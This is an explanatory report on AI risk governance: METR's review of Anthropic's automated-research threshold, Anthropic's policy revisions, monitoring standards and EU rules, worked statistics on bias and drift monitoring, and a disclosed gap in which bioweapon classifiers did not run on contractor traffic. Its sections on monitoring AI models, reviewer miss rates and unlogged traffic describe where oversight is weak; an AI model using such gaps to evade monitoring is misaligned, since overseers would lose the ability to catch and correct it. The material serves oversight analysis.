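METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold, its term for the doubling. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

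### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second, broader assessment on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are distributed as the interval suggests, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two.

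The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including all developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR also used evidence that it couldn't publish, and most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

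The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fit the points well. On that reading, Anthropic had sped up a lot but hadn't reached its threshold.

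Even a real doubling could have a cause other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI explained roughly 80% of the increase, but called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

In a comment posted after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*) offered a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it began large-scale training of models to reason step by step. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. If Anthropic simply adopted the same technique later, AI agents need not have caused the change. This objection is serious because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI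 helped much. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would make the increase look larger than it was. However, later adoption explains the start of the acceleration better than its persistence a year on. METR's reasons for attributing the continued pace to AI are redacted, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

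Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks in securities filings. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined the threshold was met.

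The company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the decision concerned the direction of the company's research.

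Acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence lags. Faster progress can show up in a benchmark trend only after the research behind it is finished. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, which METR considered plausible, it took almost four months to reach its decision. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks its models could complete would have more than doubled in that time.

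However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Meeting the threshold is supposed to lead to several measures. Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal teams that find more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes do. It must publish its progress in risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting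 the threshold.

The list does not include slowing down. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, while the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself urged the industry in a September essay to slow the pace of improvement.

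### When a company moves its own threshold

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, ended that unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

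Anthropic's main reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It still commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and increasing transparency and accountability.

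The argument is somewhat persuasive. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a company that must stop work when it crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic may have found it easier to declare the threshold met in November because doing so no longer risked triggering a pause.

But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic also gave up the commitment when it was easiest to keep, before it had required any sacrifice from the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

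A company can have good reasons to change a threshold. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and tests and threats were changing quickly enough to justify some of the revisions. According to its list of changes, Anthropic had already split its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025, one for the ability to automate entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. The current definition states the acceleration as a number, which makes it easier for outsiders to dispute the company's conclusion. It also covers the possibility METR raised in May, that progress could speed up dramatically before full automation. Anthropic seems to have revised the definition because of what it had learned, and the threshold could still be met, since the company declared it met four months later.

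The change to the threshold for new weapons is harder to defend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give relevant groups significant help but found that the models did not meet the new definition. The old wording might well have required a response that the new wording doesn't. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think the old threshold was too low, but a company that raises a threshold just as its models reach it should have to show new evidence about the danger.

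An overseer can check for this by keeping every version of a company's policy and applying the old and new definitions to the same model. If the results differ, the company should explain why before it relies on the new definition. The overseer should also compare the responses that each version requires. Anthropic made its threshold for AI research more precise, but the response it now requires after crossing that threshold is weaker than the pause it promised in 2023.

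## Turning a standard into a monitoring plan and keeping it current

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Outside standards and laws limit that freedom less than one might expect. Most of those that cover AI monitoring require a plan, someone responsible for it, and records, but let the company choose what to measure and which results would be unacceptable.

### What the main texts require

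ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI published in 2023, deals with monitoring mainly in clauses 9 and 10. Under clause 9, an organisation must choose what to measure, use methods that give valid results, and keep those results. It must also run internal audits with impartial auditors. Its top managers must review the whole system, including the monitoring results, the audit findings and any trend in nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement).

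Under Clause 10, an organisation that finds a nonconformity corrects it, deals with the consequences, looks for the cause and checks whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. It then removes the cause and later checks that the fix worked. Neither clause contains a metric or a limit, and audits and reviews take place at "planned intervals", which could mean every month or every year.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, an organisation picks metrics for the risks it has identified, starting with the most serious, and tracks those risks over time. People who did not build the system should take part in the assessments. Under Manage, the organisation decides whether to go ahead with the system, ranks the risks and responds to them. It also carries out a monitoring plan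 after release and makes someone responsible for switching the system off if it stops working as intended.

The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Its most useful requirement may be that organisations document the risks they can't measure or have chosen not to. A monitoring report usually covers only what someone measured, so a reader can easily assume that a risk doesn't exist because the report has no metric for it.

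Article 72 of the EU AI Act is binding on providers of high-risk systems, the companies that put them on the market. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that regulators can inspect.

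The Act leaves the numbers to the provider here too. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without giving a percentage.

The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is for providers of the riskiest models and is the most specific of the four texts. A company that signs it agrees to define measurable tiers of risk in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The company decides where each tier begins, but it has to include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, leave a safety margin, and set points during development that trigger lighter tests between the full evaluations. After release, it must gather evidence from users and give independent evaluators access to the model.

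| Text | Status | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification available | Measurement, internal audits, management reviews, correction, records | Metrics, limits, intervals |
| NIST framework | Voluntary, without certification | Tracking of risks, a list of unmeasured risks, someone able to switch the system off | Metrics, tolerable risk |
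| Article 72 | Law | A written plan and data collection for the system's lifetime | Metrics, sample sizes, limits |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way of complying with the law | Measurable risk tiers, yearly review of the company's framework, reports at least every six months on its most capable models, with some exceptions | Choice of tests, level of each tier |

Standards leave so much open for good reason. A limit that suits software for sorting job applications would make no sense for software that reads X-rays, and a standard that listed limits for every product would be out of date before anyone finished it. But this means a regulator can't tell from a plan's existence whether it is any good.

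### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation runs its management system as the standard requires. The auditor checks whether the organisation chose metrics, took the measurements, held the reviews and followed up the failures.

Suppose two companies sell recruitment software, and both track how much more often it wrongly rejects women than men. One treats a gap of more than 5 percentage points as a failure, while the other allows up to 15. Both measure every quarter, keep good records and investigate every result above their own limit. An auditor could certify both, even though the second company's software might wrongly reject 10% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women without causing a nonconformity.

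A good auditor would ask how the second company arrived at 15 points. The standard requires an assessment of the system's effects on people, so the auditor could challenge a limit set without any reasoning. Bad reasoning would be much harder to challenge, because the standard contains no number to compare the limit with.

Certificates also have gaps in coverage. The organisation chooses which departments and systems the certificate covers, and auditors check samples of the records. Certification normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year, and a software company may replace its underlying model several times over those three years. International standard-setters have tried to make the audits more consistent. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that certify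 organisations to ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate still has some value. A company that has kept three years of comparable measurements can discover that its product is getting worse, which it couldn't do without those records. A customer should ask for the limits and the latest results as well as the certificate.

### A worked example: a recruitment tool

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Suppose a company sells a tool that reads applications and either puts each applicant forward or rejects them. The employers who use it receive about 50,000 applications from women every quarter and a similar number from men. Recruiters would consider about 40% of each group qualified.

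The plan has to connect a legal requirement to something a person can measure on a particular day. This table covers one risk, and a full plan would have similar tables for others, such as age discrimination.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Manage risks to fundamental rights, and look for and reduce bias that could lead to discrimination |
| Risk | The tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men |
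| Metric | False rejection rate (the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects) for women, minus the rate for men |
| Sampling plan | Every quarter and after every update, 1,500 applications from women and 1,500 from men, chosen at random across all customers |
| Limit | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval above 5 percentage points |
| Record | Version of the tool, sample, ratings, calculation, decision, and the name of the person who made it |
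| Corrective action | Take a second sample within two weeks; if the combined result is still above the limit, find and remove the cause, and have people review the affected rejections |

The company needs recruiters to rate each sampled application as qualified or unqualified without seeing the tool's decision. At five minutes each, 3,000 applications take 250 hours a quarter. That is expensive, so the company may be tempted to use a cheaper metric.

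Comparing how often the tool puts women and men forward needs no ratings, but judging the result by a rule of thumb in US guidelines from 1978 would miss most of the problem here. The rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women, and puts forward 5% of unqualified applicants of either sex. It then selects 39% of men and 37.4% of women, a ratio of 96%. The ratio wouldn't fall below 80% until the tool was rejecting about 30% of qualified women. Yet with the four-point gap, the tool already wrongly rejects about 800 more qualified women every quarter than it would at the men's rate.

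In the first quarter, the recruiters rate 600 applicants of each sex as qualified. The tool had rejected 60 of the men (10%) and 84 of the women (14%). The margin of error on the four-point gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of qualified applicants. The margin is 3.7 points, so the gap is probably between 0.3 and 7.7 points. The upper end is above 5, so the company has to act.

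The first action is only to take a second sample, because this limit produces many false alarms. If the tool wrongly rejected 10% of qualified men and 10% of qualified women, chance would push the upper end of the range above 5 points in about 18% of quarters. With 1,200 qualified applicants of each sex, that falls to about 2%. In the combined samples, the tool rejected 121 of 1,200 qualified men and 166 of 1,200 qualified women. The gap is now 3.8 points, with a range of 1.2 to 6.3, so it is almost certainly real and may still be above the limit.

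The engineers find that the tool marks people down for career breaks of more than a year, which more women than men have taken. The company must correct the damage by asking employers to look again at applicants whom the tool rejected because of a career break. It must also remove the cause so that the problem doesn't recur next quarter. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an October 2025 draft of a European standard, defines corrective action as this second task.

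The engineers should also check whether the tool treats similar things, such as part-time work, the same way. They can test the new version on the old sample straight away, but they need a fresh sample to find out whether the repair works on applications they hadn't studied while making it.

The recruiters may share the tool's bias against career breaks, in which case they will rate some good applicants as unqualified and the measured gap will be too small. The company can test for this by giving some recruiters an application with a career break and others the same application without it. Error rates are also hard to measure for small groups. If 2% of applicants have a disability, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them, of whom perhaps 24 are qualified. The margin of error on their rejection rate would be about 12 percentage points, so the company would have to deliberately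 sample more applicants with disabilities or combine data from several quarters.

It would also need to know who has a disability, which is sensitive personal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added an article to the AI Act that allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would be inadequate, and they must keep the data secure, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

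Finally, the provider can't sample applications it never receives. Under Article 72, monitoring data may come from deployers, but the provider should write this into its contracts. The software should also record the data the monitoring plan will need. The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a section on events to record for post-market monitoring.

### When the European rules apply

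An official template for the plan would have made all this easier for the company. The original AI Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

The European Union justified the change as giving providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisations. That aim is reasonable, since makers of lifts and recruitment software need different plans. But a binding template would have made plans comparable. A regulator looking at ten recruitment tools may now find a different definition of a wrongful rejection in each. A short compulsory section giving the metric, sample size and limit would have made comparison much easier while preserving most of the flexibility.

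The new deadline for the guidance is 19 months later than the old one. The main duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment tools, apply from 2 December 2027, only three months after the guidance is due. A company that measures once a quarter would have time for one measurement in between, so it should start with its own plan and adjust it when the guidance appears. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

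Article 72's start date is confusing. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the monitoring duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in regulated products. On a literal reading, these providers must already monitor whether their systems comply with requirements that don't yet apply. The postponed sections also contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce Article 72 before those rules take effect.

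Many older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to new copies of the same type and model. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps much the same design could therefore gain new private customers for years without coming under these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

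If the company in the example had to redesign its tool to remove the bias, the redesign might count as a significant change and bring the whole product under the Act. This gives providers an incentive to choose a smaller, less effective repair if that would be cheaper.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and mainly gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it requires too little could make the same complaint, because a later date doesn't settle what a good monitoring plan contains.

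### The state of the European standards

Late standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. In the EU system, a law states a general requirement and a harmonised standard gives a detailed way of meeting it. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Replying to a complaint handled by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that products made to such a standard automatically count as complying with the corresponding law. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

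In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies for standards to support the AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The first of the standards is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything".

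EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The October 2025 draft had sections on post-market monitoring, serious incidents, nonconformities and changes to AI systems, and a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can therefore reuse much of its work, but its certificate doesn't give it the presumption of conformity with the Act.

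The European draft differed from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in its goal. An organisation using the ISO standard sets its own objectives for AI, while the draft equated quality with meeting all the Act's requirements for providers. This target is stricter but depends on the other standards, which are supposed to explain what meeting those requirements involves.

Those other standards were still in development in October 2026. They cover subjects including risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, data quality and bias. In July, Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in development. The bias standard would be the most useful for the recruitment company, which for now has to defend its choice of metric on its own.

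Even the finished standards may not set the missing limits. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment after May 2026. According to the summary in *AI Risk Management* from DIN, the German standards institute, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider that picks a limit of 15 points and gives objective criteria for it might comply.

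By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

To speed up their work, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain delayed AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation on the draft went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. This saves months, and the bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. But companies may build their systems around a text with known faults and have to change those systems when the next version arrives.

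Speed also makes it more important to know who is writing the standards. Industry experts do much of the work, and a harmonised standard has legal effect although no parliament votes on it. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). The Commission has also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Parliament and member states' governments would have to approve a new regulation, so it probably won't help with the drafts already in progress.

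### Ways to keep the rules current

Changing the law is the slowest and most democratic method. The Digital Omnibus was quick by EU standards, taking just over eight months from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. That was only six days before many of the original duties would have begun, so companies spent most of those months preparing for a deadline that might no longer apply.

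**Scheduled review** is the simplest alternative. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, NIST planned a formal review of its framework by 2028, and the AI Act requires the Commission to reconsider the list of high-risk uses every year. Companies can plan around fixed dates, and a review forces someone to look at rules that nobody has complained about. But AI can change a lot between reviews. Even at the older, slower doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would grow about 380-fold in five years. Intervals that long are much too long for a numerical limit, though they are tolerable for rules about process, such as the duty to hold internal audits, which don't depend on what a model can do.

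**Annexes that can change separately** hold the details that date fastest, so the Commission can amend them without reopening the rest of the law. In the AI Act, these details include the list of high-risk uses and the required contents of technical documentation. The Omnibus added another annex, which sorts AI systems into types so that the bodies that assess them can apply for the right types. This annex already has an entry for agentic AI, and the Commission can add to it.

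The Commission makes such changes through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is faster than passing a new law but involves less public debate, and the Commission can use it only to change a law's "non-essential elements". Delegated acts can also weaken protection. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2027 that relax some duties for products where other EU laws already give equal protection. Deciding whether the protection is equal will require judgement.

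**Powers to update thresholds** work in the same way but apply to a single number, such as the AI Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. They suit numbers that are expected to go out of date. However, the Commission needs time to gather evidence and draft the update, and the objection period then adds three to six months unless both institutions say earlier that they won't object.

A legislature could instead write a formula into the law, as some countries do when they link tax bands to inflation. The threshold would then change every year without a new decision, which would remove the delay. But if the formula was based on a trend that later changed, the threshold would keep moving in the wrong direction until someone intervened.

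**Codes of practice** can be much more detailed than laws. The EU code could cover risk tiers and external evaluators because it isn't a law, and it can be revised without a vote in the Parliament. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage such revisions as standards emerge. But signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law, but it can propose its own way of doing so, which the regulator has to judge case by case. Frequent revisions could also drive away signatories, which gives companies some influence over how strict each new version is.

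**Advance approval of planned changes** updates the permission for one product instead of the general rule. Congress gave this option to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, in 2022. Before then, when software improved over time, the FDA could either require a new application for every important change or let companies make changes without review. It finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

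A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results the new version has to achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but it must not release an update that fails the agreed tests.

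For example, a company might want to retrain its scan-reading software on images from new types of scanner. Its plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of tumours on a fixed set of test scans, without more false alarms than the old one. The company can then release an update within days of passing the tests.

Of these methods, only this one makes a company agree its numerical limits with a regulator before it knows the results. The company can't quietly loosen a limit after a bad result, because changing the plan generally requires a new application. The review also happens before anyone has used the new version on patients, when it is most useful.

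Approving changes in advance works well only when someone can foresee the changes and the product has a narrow purpose. The recruitment company could plan to retrain its tool every quarter and release each version only if the gap between women and men stayed under 5 points. It couldn't sensibly specify what would happen if it replaced the underlying language model with one that didn't exist yet. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know what the next version will be able to do, so an approved list of changes would be too short to be useful or so broad that approval meant little. A series of small permitted changes can also add up to a large one, so each new version needs to be compared with the original as well as its predecessor.

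The AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The difference is that providers of most systems in Annex III, including recruitment tools, assess their own systems. No outside body would examine the planned changes beforehand, so the provider could set itself easy tests.

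The methods suit different parts of a rule. The duty to have a plan, an owner and records can stay in a law for a decade. Lists of uses belong in an annex, and test methods belong in a code or standard that experts can revise every year. Numerical limits for a narrow product are best agreed in advance with a regulator, if the regulator has the staff.

The recruitment company should organise its own plan in the same way, with its procedures in one document and its metrics, sample sizes and limits in a separate schedule. It should review the schedule every quarter, and also whenever it changes the underlying model, wins a new kind of customer or receives new official guidance. For each change, it should record the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The next auditor can then see if someone raised the limit from 5 points to 8 a week after a reading of 6.3.

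## Monitoring systems after release and reporting incidents

A monitoring plan lists the data a provider needs, but after release other people hold much of that data. For example, a hospital might use software to find tumours on chest scans. Its staff can monitor the inputs (which scanners the images come from), the outputs (what share of scans the software flags) and the errors (crashes, and cases where a radiologist disagrees). They can also collect complaints and look for misuse, such as running the software on children's scans when its maker tested it only on adults.

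Chatbot providers watch the same things but put more effort into detecting misuse, because almost anyone can open an account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the classifiers that the company runs on inputs to its released models. These programs sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. Anthropic also investigates abuse by hand. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and estimates how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each one.

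Misuse figures are easy to misread. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 84% came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, a method that can't detect new ones. Anthropic's figure for the previous six months was 5,005, but it counts pieces of content rather than reports, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a trend.

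### Drift in inputs and outcomes

A system can get worse without anyone changing it, because the cases it handles change. This is called drift, and it comes in two forms. In input drift, the mix of cases changes, for example when a hospital buys new scanners. In outcome drift, which engineers usually call concept drift, the same input comes to mean something different. For example, in early 2020, cloudy patches on a chest scan became much more likely to mean Covid-19.

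A common measure of input drift is the population stability index, which banks have long used to check their credit-scoring models:

PSI = sum over all categories of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the expected share of cases in a category, usually the share when the provider tested the system, and a is the actual share now. Suppose 50% of the hospital's scans used to come from scanner A, 30% from B and 20% from C, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

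| Scanner | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

No category can contribute a negative number, so a rise in one never cancels a fall in another. By convention, a total below 0.1 counts as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating, and anything higher as a major change. The hospital's total is 0.063, so it would get no alert.

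A hospital's tumour-detection software might miss more tumours if the mix of scanners changes. If the software misses 5% of tumours on scanners A and B but 20% on scanner C, and tumours are equally common on all three, then the overall miss rate rises from 8% to 9.5% when scanner C's share of scans grows from 20% to 30%. In a hospital that scans 1,000 people with tumours a year, that is 15 more missed. The usual alert levels for such changes are rules of thumb that don't account for how well a system works on each kind of case, so the hospital would do better to set its own limit on the share of scans from scanner C.

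The index can also raise false alarms when samples are small. If nothing has changed, chance alone gives an average value of about:

(number of categories − 1) × (1 / size of old sample + 1 / size of new sample)

With ten categories and 100 cases in each sample, that comes to 0.18, well above the alert level. With 10,000 cases in each, it is 0.0018. The index also becomes infinite when a new category appears, because the formula divides by an expected share of zero. Analysts often avoid this by merging new categories into old ones, which can hide the change that matters most. A scanner the software has never been tested on deserves a separate alert, regardless of the index value.

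The index cannot detect outcome drift, because the inputs may look the same as before. To detect it, the hospital has to compare predictions with what happened to patients. If the software gives 1,000 patients a 10% chance of having a tumour, about 100 of them should have one. Chance alone would rarely shift that number by more than about 20, so 150 would be strong evidence that the predictions no longer match outcomes.

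### When outcomes arrive late or never

That comparison is possible only if the hospital learns the outcomes, and it usually learns about false alarms much sooner than about missed tumours. Suppose the software reads 10,000 scans a year, 100 of them from people with tumours. It flags 500 scans, including 90 of the 100 with tumours, and radiologists examine only the flagged scans. The other ten patients with tumours go home with a clean result. The hospital finds out about the missed tumours when these patients come back with symptoms, perhaps a year later, or never finds out because they go somewhere else.

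If drift then raises the number of missed tumours from 10 to 30, the hospital will record 70 tumours instead of 90. The drop would look like an improvement in the population's health, and staff could not tell from the records that the software had become three times as likely to miss a tumour.

If the hospital asked radiologists to read a random sample of the scans the software cleared, the results would be weak evidence of a change. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one tumour if there were ten among the 9,500 cleared scans, and about three if there were 30. But a sample expected to contain one would contain three or more about 9% of the time by chance. Testing the software on 200 old scans with known tumours is far more efficient. It would miss about 20 of them if it was working as before and about 60 if it had drifted. This test shows only how the software handles tumours like the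 old ones, so the hospital has to keep adding recent cases.

Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. A bank can't know, for example, whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. It can approve a small random share of the people its model would reject and see how many repay, accepting the losses in exchange for the information.

Evidence from medicine suggests that many organisations don't run even the checks they could. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals, 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to run these tests. The 2024 survey looked better, with about four in five hospitals that used models reporting some evaluation or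 monitoring after introducing them. But a hospital could truthfully report this after checking a model once, so the share that would notice gradual drift is probably lower.

### Sampling conversations

Chatbot providers have even less data on outcomes, because users seldom report whether an answer was right. Many providers therefore read a sample of conversations. Random sampling finds common faults, such as bad arithmetic, but often misses rare and dangerous ones.

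If a provider reads 10,000 random conversations and finds none harmful, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of harmful conversations is about 3 in 10,000. If the service handles 100 million conversations, as many as 30,000 could therefore be harmful. The limit is calculated from the chance of finding no harmful conversations in a random sample of n, which is (1 − p)ⁿ when a share p of all conversations is harmful. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n for large samples.

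To bring that limit down to 100 conversations, the provider would have to read three million and find nothing, which would take 100,000 hours at two minutes each. In practice, another AI model has to do the reading, which makes the volume manageable but introduces two new errors.

The first error is that the AI reviewer misses some harmful conversations. If it catches only 60% of them, the upper limit from a clean sample of 10,000 rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000, or 50,000 conversations in 100 million. The second error is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. About 900 of its 100,900 flags would be correct, so staff who check the flags would read more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

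A provider can find more problems by checking the conversations most likely to contain them. OpenAI used AI judges to review conversations on a large scale and found that those in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Users seemed unable to notice some of the problems the judges found, so complaints would not have revealed them.

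Worsening mood is a useful but not very selective sign of a violation. If moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they contain only 18% of all violations. A provider that searched only these conversations would miss the other 82%. It would also overstate the overall violation rate if it published the rate it found in this group. It can correct this by sampling both groups and weighting each group's result by its share of all traffic.

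All of this assumes that every conversation has some chance of being in the sample. A conversation that the provider never logged has none.

### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a very large gap in its monitoring. In May 2025 it had begun releasing models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

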